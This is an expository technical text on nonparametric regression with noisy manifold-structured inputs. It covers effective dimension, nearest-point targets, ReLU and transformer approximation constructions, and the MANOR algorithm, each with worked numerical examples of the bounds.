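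Jiao, Shen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the exponent could depend on d alone, because the tube has dimension D. In their 2026 review, Jiao, Wu and colleagues still describe removing D from the rate as an open problem for this construction. The crossover formula suggests that whether D can be removed depends on the radius. For example, if D = 20, d = 4, s = 1 and d_δ = 15, the theorem allows a radius of about n^(−1/17) and gives an exponent of 0.12. If the inputs fill a tube of that radius evenly, the best possible exponent is 0.18, which is still well below the intrinsic value of 0.33, so no proof can remove D completely at this radius. The intrinsic exponent is possible if the radius shrinks like n^(−1/6).

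### Noise without a sharp edge

Gaussian noise can push an input any distance from the manifold, so no tube contains all the data. But inputs far from the manifold are rare, so mistakes there add little to the expected squared error.

This suggests covering most of the probability rather than all of it. Weed and Bach trace the idea to work by Richard Dudley in 1968, who noted a connection to an earlier notion of entropy. *A Statistical Analysis for Supervised Deep Learning with Exponential Families* (2024) uses a related quantity, the entropic dimension, which can give faster rates than the Minkowski dimension. But the entropic dimension is still a limit as the scale goes to zero, so data that fill a tube evenly have entropic dimension D.

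Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, keep both the scale and the ignored probability above zero. Let N(b, τ) be the smallest number of cubes of side b that cover all the data except a set of probability τ. The dimension at this scale is p = log N(b, τ)/log(1/b). They build a network that approximates the target on the covered set, much as Nakada and Imaizumi do. Elsewhere the network may be wrong, but its output and the target both lie between −1 and 1, so this adds at most 4τ to the squared error. Without constants and logarithms, their bound is

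τ + b^(2s) + b^(−p)/n.

If τ is small enough, the best b gives an error of n^(−2s/(2s+p)). The proof requires τ to be below b^(4s)/4, which is 0.000025 when b = 0.1 and s = 1. Both b and τ shrink as n grows, so p depends on n. Zhang and colleagues use the term "effective Minkowski dimension" for the value of p at the best choice.

Their definition also covers mixtures. Suppose one photograph in 100,000 shows a complicated street scene and the rest show the cup. At b = 0.1, the learner can ignore the street scenes, so the effective dimension is that of the cup's loop. A learner that aims for a much smaller error has to cover the street scenes too, and the effective dimension rises.

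The exponent does not contain D, but the size of the required network still depends on D. The network's last part takes a maximum over 5^D groups of cubes, which adds about 84·5^D weights to the count in the proof. For D = 20, this is about 8 × 10^15 weights. This number does not grow with n, and the theorem absorbs it by assuming that the cubes are sufficiently small.

### Gaussian inputs with shrinking variances

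Zhang and colleagues apply their theory to Gaussian inputs that vary in all D directions, but by different amounts. In their first case, the standard deviation in the i-th direction decays exponentially, and is at most a constant times e^(−θi). Directions with a standard deviation far below b need only one layer of cubes. That leaves about log(1/b)/θ directions, apart from smaller terms.

This number depends on n because b does. If the effective dimension is p, the best b is n^(−1/(2s+p)), so log(1/b) is about log(n)/(2s+p). For large p, this makes p roughly equal to log(n)/(θp), and hence

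p ≈ √(log(n)/θ).

For θ = 1, each standard deviation is about 0.37 times the previous one. The effective dimension is 3.7 at a million examples, and doubling it takes 10^24 examples. With s = 1, the rate gives a squared error of about 0.008 at a million examples, even if D is in the thousands. If the standard deviations fall by only 10 per cent from one direction to the next (θ ≈ 0.1), the effective dimension at that sample size is about 12. When the formula gives a value above D, the ordinary rate for D dimensions applies.

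At realistic sample sizes, the theorem guarantees a slower rate than this. It multiplies the exponent by 1 − η, where η must be at least log(log n)/√(θ·log n). For θ = 1 and a million examples, η is at least 0.71, which reduces the exponent from 0.35 to 0.10. An η of 0.1 would require about 10^3,500 examples. The result therefore describes how the dimension grows, but it does not guarantee a small error for any real data set.

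In the second case, the standard deviations fall like i^(−ω) with ω above 1, so the variances fall only polynomially. The effective dimension in the theorem is n^((1+1/ω)/ω), which is smaller than n only if ω is above about 1.62. Even when the standard deviations fall very fast, with ω = 10, the effective dimension rises from 4.6 at 10^6 examples to 21 at 10^12.

Ignoring constants and a logarithm, the bound for s = 1 and ω = 10 is about 0.015 at a million examples but rises to 0.09 at 10^12. More data cannot increase the best possible error, since a learner can discard examples. The rise comes from the proof's choice of cube side, n^(−1/(2s+p)), which starts to grow again once p increases faster than log n. If the side shrinks like a power of 1/log n, the same covering argument gives a bound that keeps falling, but only like a power of log n. For inputs of this kind in very high dimension,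 the guaranteed improvement is slower than any fixed power of n until n is large enough for the D-dimensional rate to take over.

To illustrate how dimension grows with n, Zhang and colleagues used a generative network to produce pictures of daisies and estimated their intrinsic dimension from distances between near neighbours. The estimate rose with the number of pictures. The theory predicts this rise because neighbours are closer together in a larger sample, so the estimate reflects finer scales. But such estimators can also give values that are too low in small samples, even for data exactly on a manifold, so the rise alone does not show that finer scales contain more dimensions.

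## Noise that does not shrink: targets that depend only on the nearest manifold point

When the inputs fill a tube of fixed radius around a manifold, a target that is merely smooth eventually becomes as slow to learn as in the full D-dimensional space. A further assumption about the target removes this limit:

F(x) = g(π(x)),

where π(x) is the point of the manifold nearest to x, and g is a function on the manifold. The target F then has the same value everywhere on a normal fibre. The position of the handle on the turning cup comes close to this, since it does not depend on the sensor speckle.

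Suppose the learner knows the manifold. To predict at x, it can average the labels of all examples whose nearest manifold point lies within a distance b of π(x). Wu and Maggioni point out that this neighbourhood holds about n·b^d examples however thick the tube is. Extending the neighbourhood across the whole tube adds no bias, because F does not vary in the normal directions. Balancing bias and variance as before therefore gives the intrinsic rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

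Suppose the tube has radius 0.5 in the example with D = 20, d = 4, s = 1 and a million examples. The complete fibres over a patch of radius 0.1 hold about 100 examples. A round ball of radius 0.1 contains only part of each fibre and holds about 7 × 10^(−10) examples on average. Plain nearest neighbours and ordinary kernels use round balls, so they cannot exploit the assumption that the target depends only on the nearest manifold point. To do so, a learner has to find out which directions are tangential, and in a thick tube it cannot tell this from the inputs alone.

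The tube must also stay inside the region where π(x) is unique. The local reach at a point of the manifold is its distance from the nearest place where π stops being unique, and the ordinary reach is the smallest local reach. Let q be the largest ratio of an input's displacement to the local reach at its base point. Without off-manifold noise q = 0, and q must stay below 1. On a circle of radius 1, an input displaced inwards by 0.9 lies only 0.1 from the centre. If it moves by 0.01 around the centre, its nearest point on the circle moves by 0.1, ten times as far. Cloninger and Klock (2020), in *A deep network construction that adapts to intrinsic dimensionality beyond the domain*, prove that 1/(1 − q) is the largest possible magnification for any manifold with positive reach. For s = 1, F can therefore be up to 1/(1 − q) times as steep as g.

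### Low dimension as a property of the task

When data lie exactly on a manifold, the inputs themselves are low-dimensional. Here the inputs vary in all D directions, and only their relation to the labels is low-dimensional. These two dimensions can differ even without noise. Cloninger and Klock illustrate this with a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled into a spiral. One target varies in both directions of the sheet, and another depends only on the nearest point of a single curve in it. The theorems for exact manifolds use dimension 2 for both. With s = 1, that means about 100 weights for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the target that depends on the curve needs only about 10.

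Cloninger and Klock also study targets that depend on the distance to a set instead of on the nearest point in it. A class label, for instance, may depend only on how close the input is to one of a few typical examples. If the target is a sum of functions of smoothness s, each applied to the squared distance from a finite set of points, the rate is n^(−2s/(2s+1)) up to logarithms. This matches the rate for a function of one variable, even if the inputs fill the cube.

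The disadvantage is that the assumption is hard to check. One can look for low dimension in the inputs by examining how neighbouring inputs spread, but checking a property of the task requires examining inputs and labels together.

### A flat manifold gives the multi-index model

If the manifold is a flat d-dimensional subspace, π is an ordinary linear projection. Let the columns of a D-by-d matrix G be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The nearest point to x is then GGᵀx, and the target has the form

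F(x) = f(Gᵀx),

where Gᵀx is a list of d weighted sums of the coordinates. Statisticians call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model if d = 1. A flat subspace has infinite reach, so the tube can have any radius.

By the chain rule, the gradient of F at every x lies in the same subspace, the span of G. Many methods estimate this subspace by pooling slopes from the whole data set. For a single-index model, suitable methods can estimate the direction with error of order n^(−1/2), and kernel estimators attain the minimax rate for one variable. On a curved manifold, the gradient at x lies in the tangent space at π(x), which turns as π(x) moves. Slopes from distant parts of the data then lie in different subspaces, so pooling them all would make the estimate less accurate.

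If h can be any smooth function that compresses D coordinates to a few features, targets of the form f(h(x)) are generally harder to learn than targets that depend only on the nearest manifold point. With one feature and f(t) = t, the composition is simply h, so the class contains every smooth function of D variables. Wu and Maggioni cite a 2009 result by Juditsky and co-authors that the best rate for general compositions still depends on D, although a smoother h can improve it. Nearest-point projection avoids this problem because the manifold determines it completely, so a learner that has located the d-dimensional surface has also learned the projection.

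### When the target varies off the manifold

The assumption fails if the label depends on the displacement as well as the nearest point. Suppose people rate how grainy each photograph of the cup looks. The rating depends on the amount of speckle and hardly at all on the angle, so projecting to the loop would discard the information needed to predict the rating.

Milder failures of the assumption that F is constant along fibres leave a limited error. The best approximation to F under this assumption is its average over each fibre, which leaves a squared error equal to the variance of F along the fibres. For s = 1 and slope at most 1, this variance is at most r² in a tube of radius r, or 0.01 if r = 0.1. Learning a generic target in such a tube also slows at an error of r². The assumption therefore does little harm until the desired error falls below r². Beyond that point, a learner that makes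 the assumption stops improving, while one that does not make it improves at the very slow D-dimensional rate.

Wu and Maggioni include a test case in which the target depends only approximately on the nearest point of a manifold. A particle follows Langevin dynamics, moving under a force and random kicks. The target is the hitting probability, the chance that the particle reaches a given region.

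### When the clean input has also moved along the manifold

Noise with a tangential part causes a different problem. Suppose someone judges how far the handle sticks out, then the turntable slips by a random angle, and then the camera takes the photograph. The label belongs to the angle before the slip, but the nearest point on the loop corresponds to the angle after it. Statisticians call this errors in variables.

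If z is the clean point and the label is g(z) plus label noise, the best prediction from the recorded input x is the average of g over all clean points that could have produced x, weighted by their probability. If all starting angles are equally likely and the slip u has density f, this average is

g̃(x) = ∫ g(x − u) f(u) du,

which is a smoothed version of g. *Identification and well-posedness in nonparametric models with independence conditions* (2012) gives the same formula for Berkson errors, which are independent of the recorded value instead of the true one. For example, a thermostat's setting is recorded exactly, while the room's temperature varies around it. A regression that ignores such errors estimates g̃ instead of g, as *Simultaneous inference for Berkson errors-in-variables regression under fixed design* (2020) points out.

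The faster g varies, the more g̃ differs from it. If the slip is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in radians, smoothing multiplies a wave with k cycles per turn by exp(−k²σ²/2). When σ is 10 degrees, a target with one cycle per turn keeps 98 per cent of its height, while a target with ten cycles, such as the brightness of a striped pattern at one spot, keeps 22 per cent.

g̃ is the right target for predicting labels from new photographs with the same kind of slip, since no function of the photograph can do better. It is also smoother than g, so it is no harder to learn. But predicting for a table that no longer slips requires g itself, which means reversing the smoothing by dividing each wave by exp(−k²σ²/2). This division also magnifies the sampling error of about 1/√n. The magnified error reaches order 1 when k is about √(ln n)/σ, so faster waves are lost. If g has smoothness s, the lost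 waves contribute a squared error of about (σ²/ln n)^s. For s = 1, going from a million examples to a trillion only halves this error.

Fan and Truong established this theory in 1993. *Partial heteroscedastic deconvolution estimation in nonparametric regression* (2026) restates their result that the best rate depends on how quickly the damping factor falls as k grows. For very smooth errors, such as Gaussian errors, the best rate is only logarithmic. *Gaussian Processes with Errors in Variables* (2019) describes the resulting estimators as highly inefficient in practice unless each clean input has been measured more than once.

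Ordinary speckle also has a tangential part, but it is tiny. In the earlier example, with a sensor error of 0.01 in each number, the total displacement is 3.9, while the displacement along the loop is only about 0.01, a turn of roughly 0.02 degrees. Cloninger and Klock's simplification that unstructured noise lies in the normal directions is therefore a good approximation here.

The assumption holds exactly when the manifold is flat and the noise is Gaussian, with equal variance in all directions and independent of the clean point. The squared distance from x to a clean point z is the squared distance from x to π(x) plus the squared distance from π(x) to z. The first term is the same for every z, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The best prediction therefore depends only on π(x) and has the form g̃(π(x)), with g̃ in place of g.

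When the manifold is curved, the best predictor is only approximately constant along each fibre, because the amount of smoothing changes along the fibre. On a circle of radius 1 with clean points spread evenly, for example, an input at distance ρ from the centre leaves the clean point's position along the arc uncertain by about σ/√ρ when σ is small. This is 1.4σ at ρ = 0.5 and 0.8σ at ρ = 1.5.

### A network made of long, narrow bumps

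Cloninger and Klock prove that a ReLU network can approximate F throughout the tube with about as many weights as it needs on the manifold alone. They assume s ≤ 1. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose points z₁, …, z_K on the manifold that are more than δ apart, and keep adding points until no more fit. Every point of the manifold is then within δ of one of them.
2. Place a bump around each zᵢ that is narrow in the tangential directions and wide in the normal ones.
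3. Divide each bump by the sum of all bumps at the same input, so that the results ηᵢ(x) add up to 1.
4. Output the weighted average Σ g(zᵢ)·ηᵢ(x).

Before normalisation, the bump around zᵢ is

max(0, 1 − (‖x − zᵢ‖/(p·τᵢ))² − (‖Pᵢᵀ(x − zᵢ)‖/(h·δ))²).

Here τᵢ is the local reach at zᵢ, and Pᵢᵀ extracts the d tangential coordinates of a displacement. The constants are p = (1 + q)/2 and h = 6(1 + q)/(1 − q). The bump is positive inside an ellipsoid whose tangential width shrinks with δ and whose normal width stays comparable to the reach. Since p > q, the ellipsoid contains the whole fibre over zᵢ.

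The term with ‖x − zᵢ‖ excludes other parts of the manifold. On a circle, zᵢ and the point opposite it both have tangential coordinate zero. Without this term, the bump would also be positive at the opposite point and would mix in a label from the far side of the circle.

At any input x, the only bumps that contribute are those whose centres are at most 72δ/(1 − q)² from π(x) along the manifold. If g changes by at most L·t^s over a distance t, the weighted average therefore differs from F(x) by at most L·(72δ/(1 − q)²)^s. The normal displacement of x affects this bound only through q.

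The number of bumps is at most 3^d·d^(d/2)·V·δ^(−d), where V is the manifold's volume. Each bump covers complete fibres, so covering the manifold is enough to cover the tube. Round bumps of radius δ would also have to cover the fibres. In the tube of radius 0.5 with D = 20, d = 4 and δ = 0.1, this would take about 5^16 (150 billion) times as many bumps.

An approximation error of ε requires δ to be proportional to ε^(1/s), which gives the familiar count of ε^(−d/s), but the constants are large. With L = 1, s = 1, q = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the error bound requires δ ≈ 0.00035, so δ^(−4) is about 7 × 10^13, compared with 10^4 for ε^(−4).

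ReLU layers can compute the bumps because the bumps consist of linear maps and squares. Normalising the bumps requires dividing by their sum, which is feasible because the sum is never close to zero. The network has about ε^(−d/s)·D·log D·log²(1/ε) weights, up to constants that depend on the manifold and on q. Only the last layer contains the values g(zᵢ). The earlier layers describe the manifold, so networks for different targets on the same manifold can share them. If the last layer contains the points zᵢ instead, the network approximates π(x) and thus removes the noise.

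For regression with Gaussian label noise of variance 1, Cloninger and Klock show that the empirical risk minimiser over networks of suitable size has an expected squared error of at most a constant times

D·log³D·(log n)^(10s/(2s+d))·n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The constant does not depend on D or n. With D = 20, d = 4, s = 1 and a million examples, the last factor is 0.01, but the factors before it multiply to about 43,000. So the theorem establishes the exponent but does not guarantee a small error at this sample size.

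They also derive a rate for two-class problems in which the probability of a class depends only on π(x). The rate is faster when fewer inputs lie near the boundary where both classes are equally likely. If the gap between the two class probabilities is below t for at most a share of order t^β of the inputs, the excess over the lowest possible misclassification rate is at most about n^(−s(β+1)/(s(β+2)+d)), up to logarithms. For d = 4, s = 1 and a million examples, this is 0.1 if β = 0 and 0.006 if β = 2.

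### How a transformer carries out the same construction

Shen, Havrilla and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds*, build the same weighted average with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer stores its data as a list of short vectors called tokens. An attention head updates token hᵢ by adding

Σⱼ σ(⟨Qhᵢ, Khⱼ⟩)·Vhⱼ,

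where Q, K and V are matrices of weights. In practice σ is usually the softmax function, which turns the inner products into positive weights that add up to 1, but Shen and colleagues use a ReLU. Each transformer block combines many heads with a small ordinary network that acts on every token separately.

Every token in the construction has five entries. Two hold data, two encode the token's position in the list as a point on a quarter circle, and one is a constant. Each of the D input coordinates starts in its own token. An attention head with large weights can use the position codes to make the inner product negative for every pair of tokens except one. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only one chosen token acts on another.

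The attention inner product ⟨Qhᵢ, Khⱼ⟩ multiplies entries of two tokens, so a fixed number of blocks can compute products and squares exactly. A ReLU network built with Yarotsky's method needs depth of order log(1/ε) to approximate them to within ε. Multiple heads can also compute the squared distances to all the points zᵢ in parallel.

Division uses the geometric series

1/t = c·(1 + (1 − ct) + (1 − ct)² + …),

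where c is chosen so that 1 − ct lies between −1 and 1. If ct = 0.5, ten terms give 1/t with a relative error of about 0.001. The number of terms needed grows like log(1/ε). Repeated multiplication produces the powers quickly, since three rounds of doubling give every power up to the eighth. The whole transformer therefore needs a depth of only order d + log log(1/ε).

It compensates for this by being extremely wide. The numbers of heads and tokens are both of order

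D·ε^(−d/s)·(1 − q)^(−2d).

For D = 20, d = 4, s = 1, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.5, this is about 50 million with the constants set to one. The weights can be as large as D²·ε^(−(2d+8)/s)·(1 − q)^(−2d−8), or about 3 × 10^23 in the same example. Allowing such large weights hardly affects the statistical bound, which depends on the logarithm of their size, but it makes the construction very different from transformers trained in practice.

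### What the bound for transformers guarantees

Shen and colleagues prove that the empirical risk minimiser over transformers of this size has an expected squared error of at most about

(1 − q)^(−2d)·D²·d³·n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the manifold's volume. They describe this as a denoising effect, since the error goes to zero while the noise in the inputs stays the same.

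For d = 4, the factor (1 − q)^(−2d) is 256 when the tube extends to half the local reach, and 10^8 when it extends to nine tenths. It arises because a bump can influence inputs whose nearest manifold points are up to 72δ/(1 − q)² away. To keep the error fixed, δ must shrink in proportion to (1 − q)², so the number of bumps grows like (1 − q)^(−2d). A learner that already knew the manifold would avoid this factor, because it could average over complete fibres, and the bias of that average depends only on distances along the manifold. The factor therefore comes from using straight ellipsoids to follow a curved set of fibres, and does not show that learning must become this hard.

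With D = 20, d = 4 and q = 0.5, the factors in front of n^(−2s/(2s+d)) multiply to about 6.6 million. For s = 1, the bound falls below 1 only after about 3 × 10^20 examples. Much of this comes from the choice of network size. The proof bounds the squared error by ε² + C·ε^(−d/s)/n, where C stands for the 6.6 million, and then chooses ε as if C were 1. A smaller network that balances the two terms with C included gives

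(C/n)^(2s/(2s+d)).

This falls below 1 at 6.6 million examples and reaches 0.01 at about 7 × 10^12 examples, compared with 3 × 10^26 for the original choice. For the photographs of the cup, though, D² alone is about 2 × 10^10.

The theorem assumes exact labels, so only the inputs are noisy. Its rate, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it is the minimax rate for noisy labels. With exact labels and inputs exactly on the manifold, copying the label of the nearest example gives a squared error of about n^(−2s/d). For a million examples with d = 4 and s = 1, this is about 0.001, compared with 0.01 at the theorem's rate. Cloninger and Klock's theorem covers noisy labels, so the assumption about the target does not require exact labels.

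Both constructions are limited to s ≤ 1, and Shen and colleagues expect that their proof would treat a smoother target as if s were 1. The usual way to benefit from a smoother g is to replace each constant g(zᵢ) with a local polynomial, but this requires an accurate tangential coordinate for π(x). For example, an input may lie 0.5 outside a circle of radius 1, with its nearest point 0.1 along the arc from zᵢ. The input's own tangential coordinate is about 0.15, because the fibres spread apart as they leave the circle. A linear term evaluated at 0.15 instead of 0.1 has an error proportional to δ, as does the constant it replaces. Wu and Maggioni note that exploiting s = 2 requires control over how the normal spaces turn from point to point.

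The argument that isolates one pair of tokens needs an activation that can be exactly zero, so it does not extend to softmax attention, which most transformers use.

### Tests on arithmetic and on noisy photographs

Shen and colleagues first compared small transformers with ordinary ReLU networks on two arithmetic tasks: squaring the sum of D numbers and computing the dot product of two lists of D numbers. Each pair of models had roughly the same number of parameters and trained on 10,000 examples. The table gives the mean squared error on 50,000 test examples, averaged over 30 runs.

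| Task | D | Parameters | Transformer | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of a sum | 2 | about 450 | 0.00094 | 0.0031 |
| Square of a sum | 4 | about 4,500 | 0.0104 | 0.0307 |
| Dot product | 4 | about 450 | 0.0061 | 0.0192 |
| Dot product | 8 | about 4,500 | 0.0069 | 0.0339 |

The transformers' errors were three to five times smaller. This supports the claim that attention suits multiplication, but the tasks involve no tube, no off-manifold noise and no change in sample size, so they do not test the learning rate. Wu and Maggioni object that none of the transformer tests was a regression with a nonlinear manifold.

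In the other experiment, Shen and colleagues added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the pixels of ImageNet's validation images and passed them through a pretrained vision transformer, which turns each image into 196 tokens of 768 numbers. They estimated the intrinsic dimension before and after this step from the distances between each image and its 30 nearest neighbours. Without noise, both estimates were about 25. As the noise grew, the estimate for the pixels rose quickly, while the estimate for the transformer's output stayed at about 25. For images of water buffalo alone, the estimates without noise were about 15 for the pixels and 18 for the output, and noise again noticeably changed only the estimate for the pixels.

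This is evidence that an ordinary trained transformer, with softmax attention and realistic weights, can suppress noise that spreads over all pixels. It does not show that the network projects each image to its nearest clean one, because the estimated dimension could stay the same even if noise moved every output to a different point on a 25-dimensional set. Shen and colleagues do not claim that the effect is specific to transformers, since earlier work suggests that other networks may have it too.

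Both theorems also assume an exact empirical risk minimiser, which nobody can compute in general. Cloninger and Klock's regression bound extends to any network of the right size if one adds the expected gap between the network's training error and the minimum, but this gap is usually unmeasurable. At the time, they knew of practical methods that achieve the intrinsic rate only in special cases: inputs exactly on the manifold, a flat manifold, or a curve along which g always rises or always falls, with exact labels.

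## Algorithms that find the manifold's directions from the labels

To exploit a target of the form F(x) = g(π(x)), a learner has to find the directions tangent to the manifold. When the data lie in a tube of fixed radius, the inputs in a small ball don't reveal these directions. A ball wider than the tube would reveal more, but if the tube's radius is comparable to the reach, the manifold bends substantially inside such a ball. The learner can get the missing information about the tangent directions from the labels.

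### Every gradient is tangential

Because F is constant along each normal fibre, its gradient is tangential everywhere in the tube, even far from the manifold. Wu and Maggioni give the exact formula. If q is the point of the manifold nearest to x and z = x − q, then

∇F(q + z) = E·(I − S_z)^(−1)·Dg(q)ᵀ.

The columns of E are d perpendicular unit vectors tangent to the manifold at q, Dg(q) contains the slopes of g along them, and I is the identity matrix. S_z is a d-by-d matrix that describes how strongly the manifold curves towards z. On a circle of radius 1, the middle factor is 1/ρ for an input at distance ρ from the centre, so it changes only the gradient's length.

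For a curve, one non-zero gradient thus gives the tangent direction for a whole fibre. On a surface, the gradient of a single label gives only one line in the tangent plane, and this line can turn along the fibre. Suppose a label on a cylinder of radius 1 rises equally fast around the cylinder and along it. Its gradient makes an angle of 45 degrees with the axis on the surface, 63 degrees at a distance of 0.5 inside the surface, and 34 degrees at a distance of 0.5 outside it. The gradients of two labels span the same tangent plane at all three points if they point in different directions. Wu and Maggioni therefore let each label be a list of p numbers that all depend on the same nearest point. For the turning cup, the list could contain the handle's sideways position and its position towards the camera.

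The hard part is estimating the gradients. Small round balls contain too few examples, and choosing better neighbourhoods requires knowing the tangential directions, which the learner does not yet know.

### Slicing a curve by its labels

Wu and Maggioni (2024), in *Conditional Regression for the Nonlinear Single-Variable Model*, solved this problem for curves by first dividing the range of the labels into intervals. The inputs whose labels fall in one interval form a slice. If the label rises steadily along the curve, a slice consists of the complete fibres over a short piece of the curve, so it is shaped like a thin disc. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most and least, then gives the tangent direction as the one with the smallest variance.

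Off-manifold noise helps at this step because it widens the disc relative to its thickness. The main theorem requires the spread in each normal direction to be many times the shortest useful slice length. If the slices are instead much longer than they are wide, the direction of largest variance approximates the tangent.

*Conditional regression for single-index models* (Lanteri, Maggioni and Vigogna, 2022) had used slices for a straight line, where every slice has the same thin direction, so the algorithm can combine all the estimates. On a curve, each slice needs its own direction. The algorithm for curves assigns a new input to a slice mainly by its distance along that slice's thin direction. A small weight on ordinary distance keeps it from choosing a distant slice whose disc lies in the same plane as the input. The algorithm then predicts from averages of the labels in short intervals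 along the thin direction.

For s between 1/2 and 1, the squared error is at most about n^(−2s/(2s+1))·log n, plus a term that does not shrink with n when the labels are noisy and a further term for parts of the curve where inputs are rare. The second term persists because label noise prevents the slices from becoming arbitrarily short. If the label noise is 0.1 and the target has slope 1, examples with almost equal labels come from a stretch of curve about 0.1 long, however narrow the label interval. The algorithm replaces this stretch with a straight line, which misplaces an input along the curve by roughly the length of the stretch times the input's distance from the curve, divided by the reach. If the inputs' spread perpendicular to the curve is a tenth of the reach, the error in position is about 0.01 and the squared prediction error about 0.0001.

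This floor is part of an upper bound. Wu and Maggioni do not prove that the error must stay above it, but their experiments are consistent with a floor. For circular arcs in 20 dimensions with label noise of 0.03, the error had almost stopped falling at a million examples. For a winding curve in three dimensions with label noise of 0.2, it fell only like n^(−0.17) between 100,000 and a million examples, compared with a benchmark of n^(−0.67). Without label noise, the slices can keep shrinking, and the bound becomes n^(−2)·log³n for labels that rise or fall steadily along a curve with no sparse regions.

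### MANOR: from labels to a first estimate

Wu and Maggioni's later algorithm, Multiscale Anisotropic Local Regression (MANOR), removes the floor and handles manifolds of any dimension. It uses similar labels only to make a first, rough estimate of the tangent spaces. After that it chooses neighbours by position.

In its first phase, MANOR takes each example in turn as an anchor and collects the inputs whose labels lie within a fixed distance of the anchor's label. These inputs can come from several places on the manifold. For example, the handle of the cup is equally far to the side shortly before and shortly after it reaches its extreme position, and a patterned object could produce the same label at quite distant angles. MANOR therefore keeps only the inputs inside a ball around the anchor, and has to choose the ball's radius:

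- If the radius is too small, the ball cuts the fibres short and the inputs spread equally in all directions.
- At a suitable radius, the ball holds most or all of each fibre over one small patch. The d smallest variances are then tangential and much smaller than the other D − d.
- If the radius is too large, the ball reaches another patch with the same labels, which creates a large variance in the direction between the patches.

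MANOR picks the radius using the score log(λ̄/λ_tan) + log(λ̄/λ₁), where λ₁ is the largest variance, λ_tan is the largest of the d smallest variances, and λ̄ is the geometric mean of those in between. If the tangential variances are 0.01 and the normal ones are 0.25, the score is log 25, or 3.2. If a second patch raises λ₁ to 4, the score drops to 0.4. MANOR then averages the estimated tangent spaces of neighbouring anchors, which reduces the influence of a bad estimate.

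### Why refinement takes many rounds

The first estimate is too rough for accurate prediction. Consider an ellipsoid with half-width b in the estimated tangential directions and h in the others, where h is large enough to include complete fibres. If the estimated tangent space is tilted from the true one by an angle whose sine is Δ, moving a distance h across the ellipsoid also shifts a point by Δ·h along the manifold. The ellipsoid then covers a stretch of the manifold of about b + Δ·h, instead of b. With h = 1 and Δ = 0.1, reducing b from 0.1 to 0.001 only halves the stretch but discards most of the examples.

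The second phase therefore reduces the tilt and the width together. Each round has three steps:

1. Around each example, fit a linear function to the labels in its current ellipsoid. The slopes form a D-by-p matrix G.
2. At each point, average the matrices GGᵀ from nearby examples. The d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the new tangent space.
3. Shorten the ellipsoids along the manifold by a fixed factor, about 8 per cent when d = 2, and keep their width across it roughly constant.

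Averaging the products GGᵀ instead of the slopes G matters near a maximum of a label. The slopes on the two sides of the maximum have opposite signs and would cancel in an average, but the products do not.

At points where Dg has rank d, a round with width b leaves a tilt of order b². The tangent spaces of the neighbours turn in opposite directions on opposite sides of the centre, so most of their effect cancels. With b = 0.1, the new tilt is about 0.01, which is small enough for a narrower ellipsoid. The rounds can continue as long as the data resolve a normal slope of size b². An ellipsoid holds about n·b^d examples spread over a distance of about 1 in the normal directions, so the standard error of a normal slope is about 1/√(n·b^d). Setting this equal to b² gives

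b = n^(−1/(d+4)), and hence a tilt of about n^(−2/(d+4)).

In the third phase, MANOR predicts with a weighted average of the labels in the final ellipsoids. For s = 2, a plain average has a bias of only b², because the target's linear changes on opposite sides of the centre cancel. The squared error is therefore about b⁴, or n^(−4/(d+4)) up to logarithms, which is the intrinsic rate for s = 2. With d = 4 and a million examples, b is 0.18, an ellipsoid holds about 1,000 examples, the tilt is about 0.03, and the squared error is about 0.001.

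The floor disappears because the later rounds do not select examples by label. In those rounds, a noisy label adds only random error to a regression, which averages out with more examples.

### What the theorem requires

Wu and Maggioni prove these rates for a closed manifold, meaning one without an edge, and a target whose slopes change at a bounded rate. The tube's radius R must be less than two thirds of the reach. In the first phase, the ball's radius must exceed 2R so that the ball contains complete fibres, and the proof also requires it to be less than 1.5 times the reach. The two-thirds limit on R is stricter than these bounds imply and comes from another step of the proof. The manifold's curvature times the normal spread must also be small, and the label noise in the first phase must be less than an eighth of the label window.

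The theorem formally allows as few as d label components, but almost no g with exactly d components meets its conditions. The values of such a g fill a bounded region of d-dimensional space, and Dg cannot have rank d at a point that g maps to the edge of this region. When d is at least 2, the edge contains infinitely many points, but the theorem allows Dg to lose rank at only finitely many. When d = 1, the edge consists of a maximum and a minimum. Points on both sides of a maximum have the same label, and Wu and Maggioni note that this violates their condition on the first phase once the label window is fine enough. In effect the theorem requires more than d components, as their abstract states. For the cup, the handle's sideways and forward positions together are enough, but its sideways position alone is not.

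It is not known whether similar guarantees hold when the label has fewer than d components, such as a single label on a surface. The version of MANOR in the theorem also takes d, the tube's radius, the noise level and several other scales as inputs.

Constructing the estimator takes about n²·D·(D + p)·log n operations, compared with D²·n·log n for the earlier curve algorithm. For a million examples with D = 20 and p = 3, that is about 6 × 10^15 operations, compared with about 6 × 10^9.

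The constants grow only polynomially in D and p if d, the ratio of the manifold's volume to the d-th power of its reach, and the other relative scales stay fixed, but the polynomial has a high degree. The minimum number of examples the theorem requires grows roughly like D^(12+d/2), so doubling D multiplies it by about 8,000 when d = 2. With D = 20, p = 3, d = 2 and the unknown constants set to one, it exceeds 10^17. This growth is far slower than exponential when D is large, but the theorem does not cover sample sizes that anyone can collect.

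### A lower bound when the labels are noisy

If the label noise has a fixed positive size, no method can guarantee a better exponent than 4/(d+4), even if it is given the manifold. Once the manifold is known, the displacement of an input carries no information about g, so the problem is ordinary regression on a d-dimensional manifold. The classical bump argument then applies, with each bump extended along complete fibres. Wu and Maggioni prove this limit for a broader class of targets than the one MANOR handles. For the narrower class, their proof of the same exponent requires that enough bumps fit within all of MANOR's conditions.

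They also show that not knowing the manifold does not worsen the exponent. Their proof lists finitely many candidate pairs of a manifold and a function, and picks the pair that fits the data best. The manifold affects the prediction only through its position and tangent spaces. If the manifold is three times differentiable, its tangent spaces vary as smoothly as the target, so describing them takes no more candidates, in order of magnitude, than describing g. This method does not need MANOR's conditions on how the labels reveal the tangent spaces, but the list is too long to search in practice. For a million examples and d = 4, it has about e^1000 entries, with constants set to one. Wu and Maggioni do not know whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same exponent under such weak conditions.

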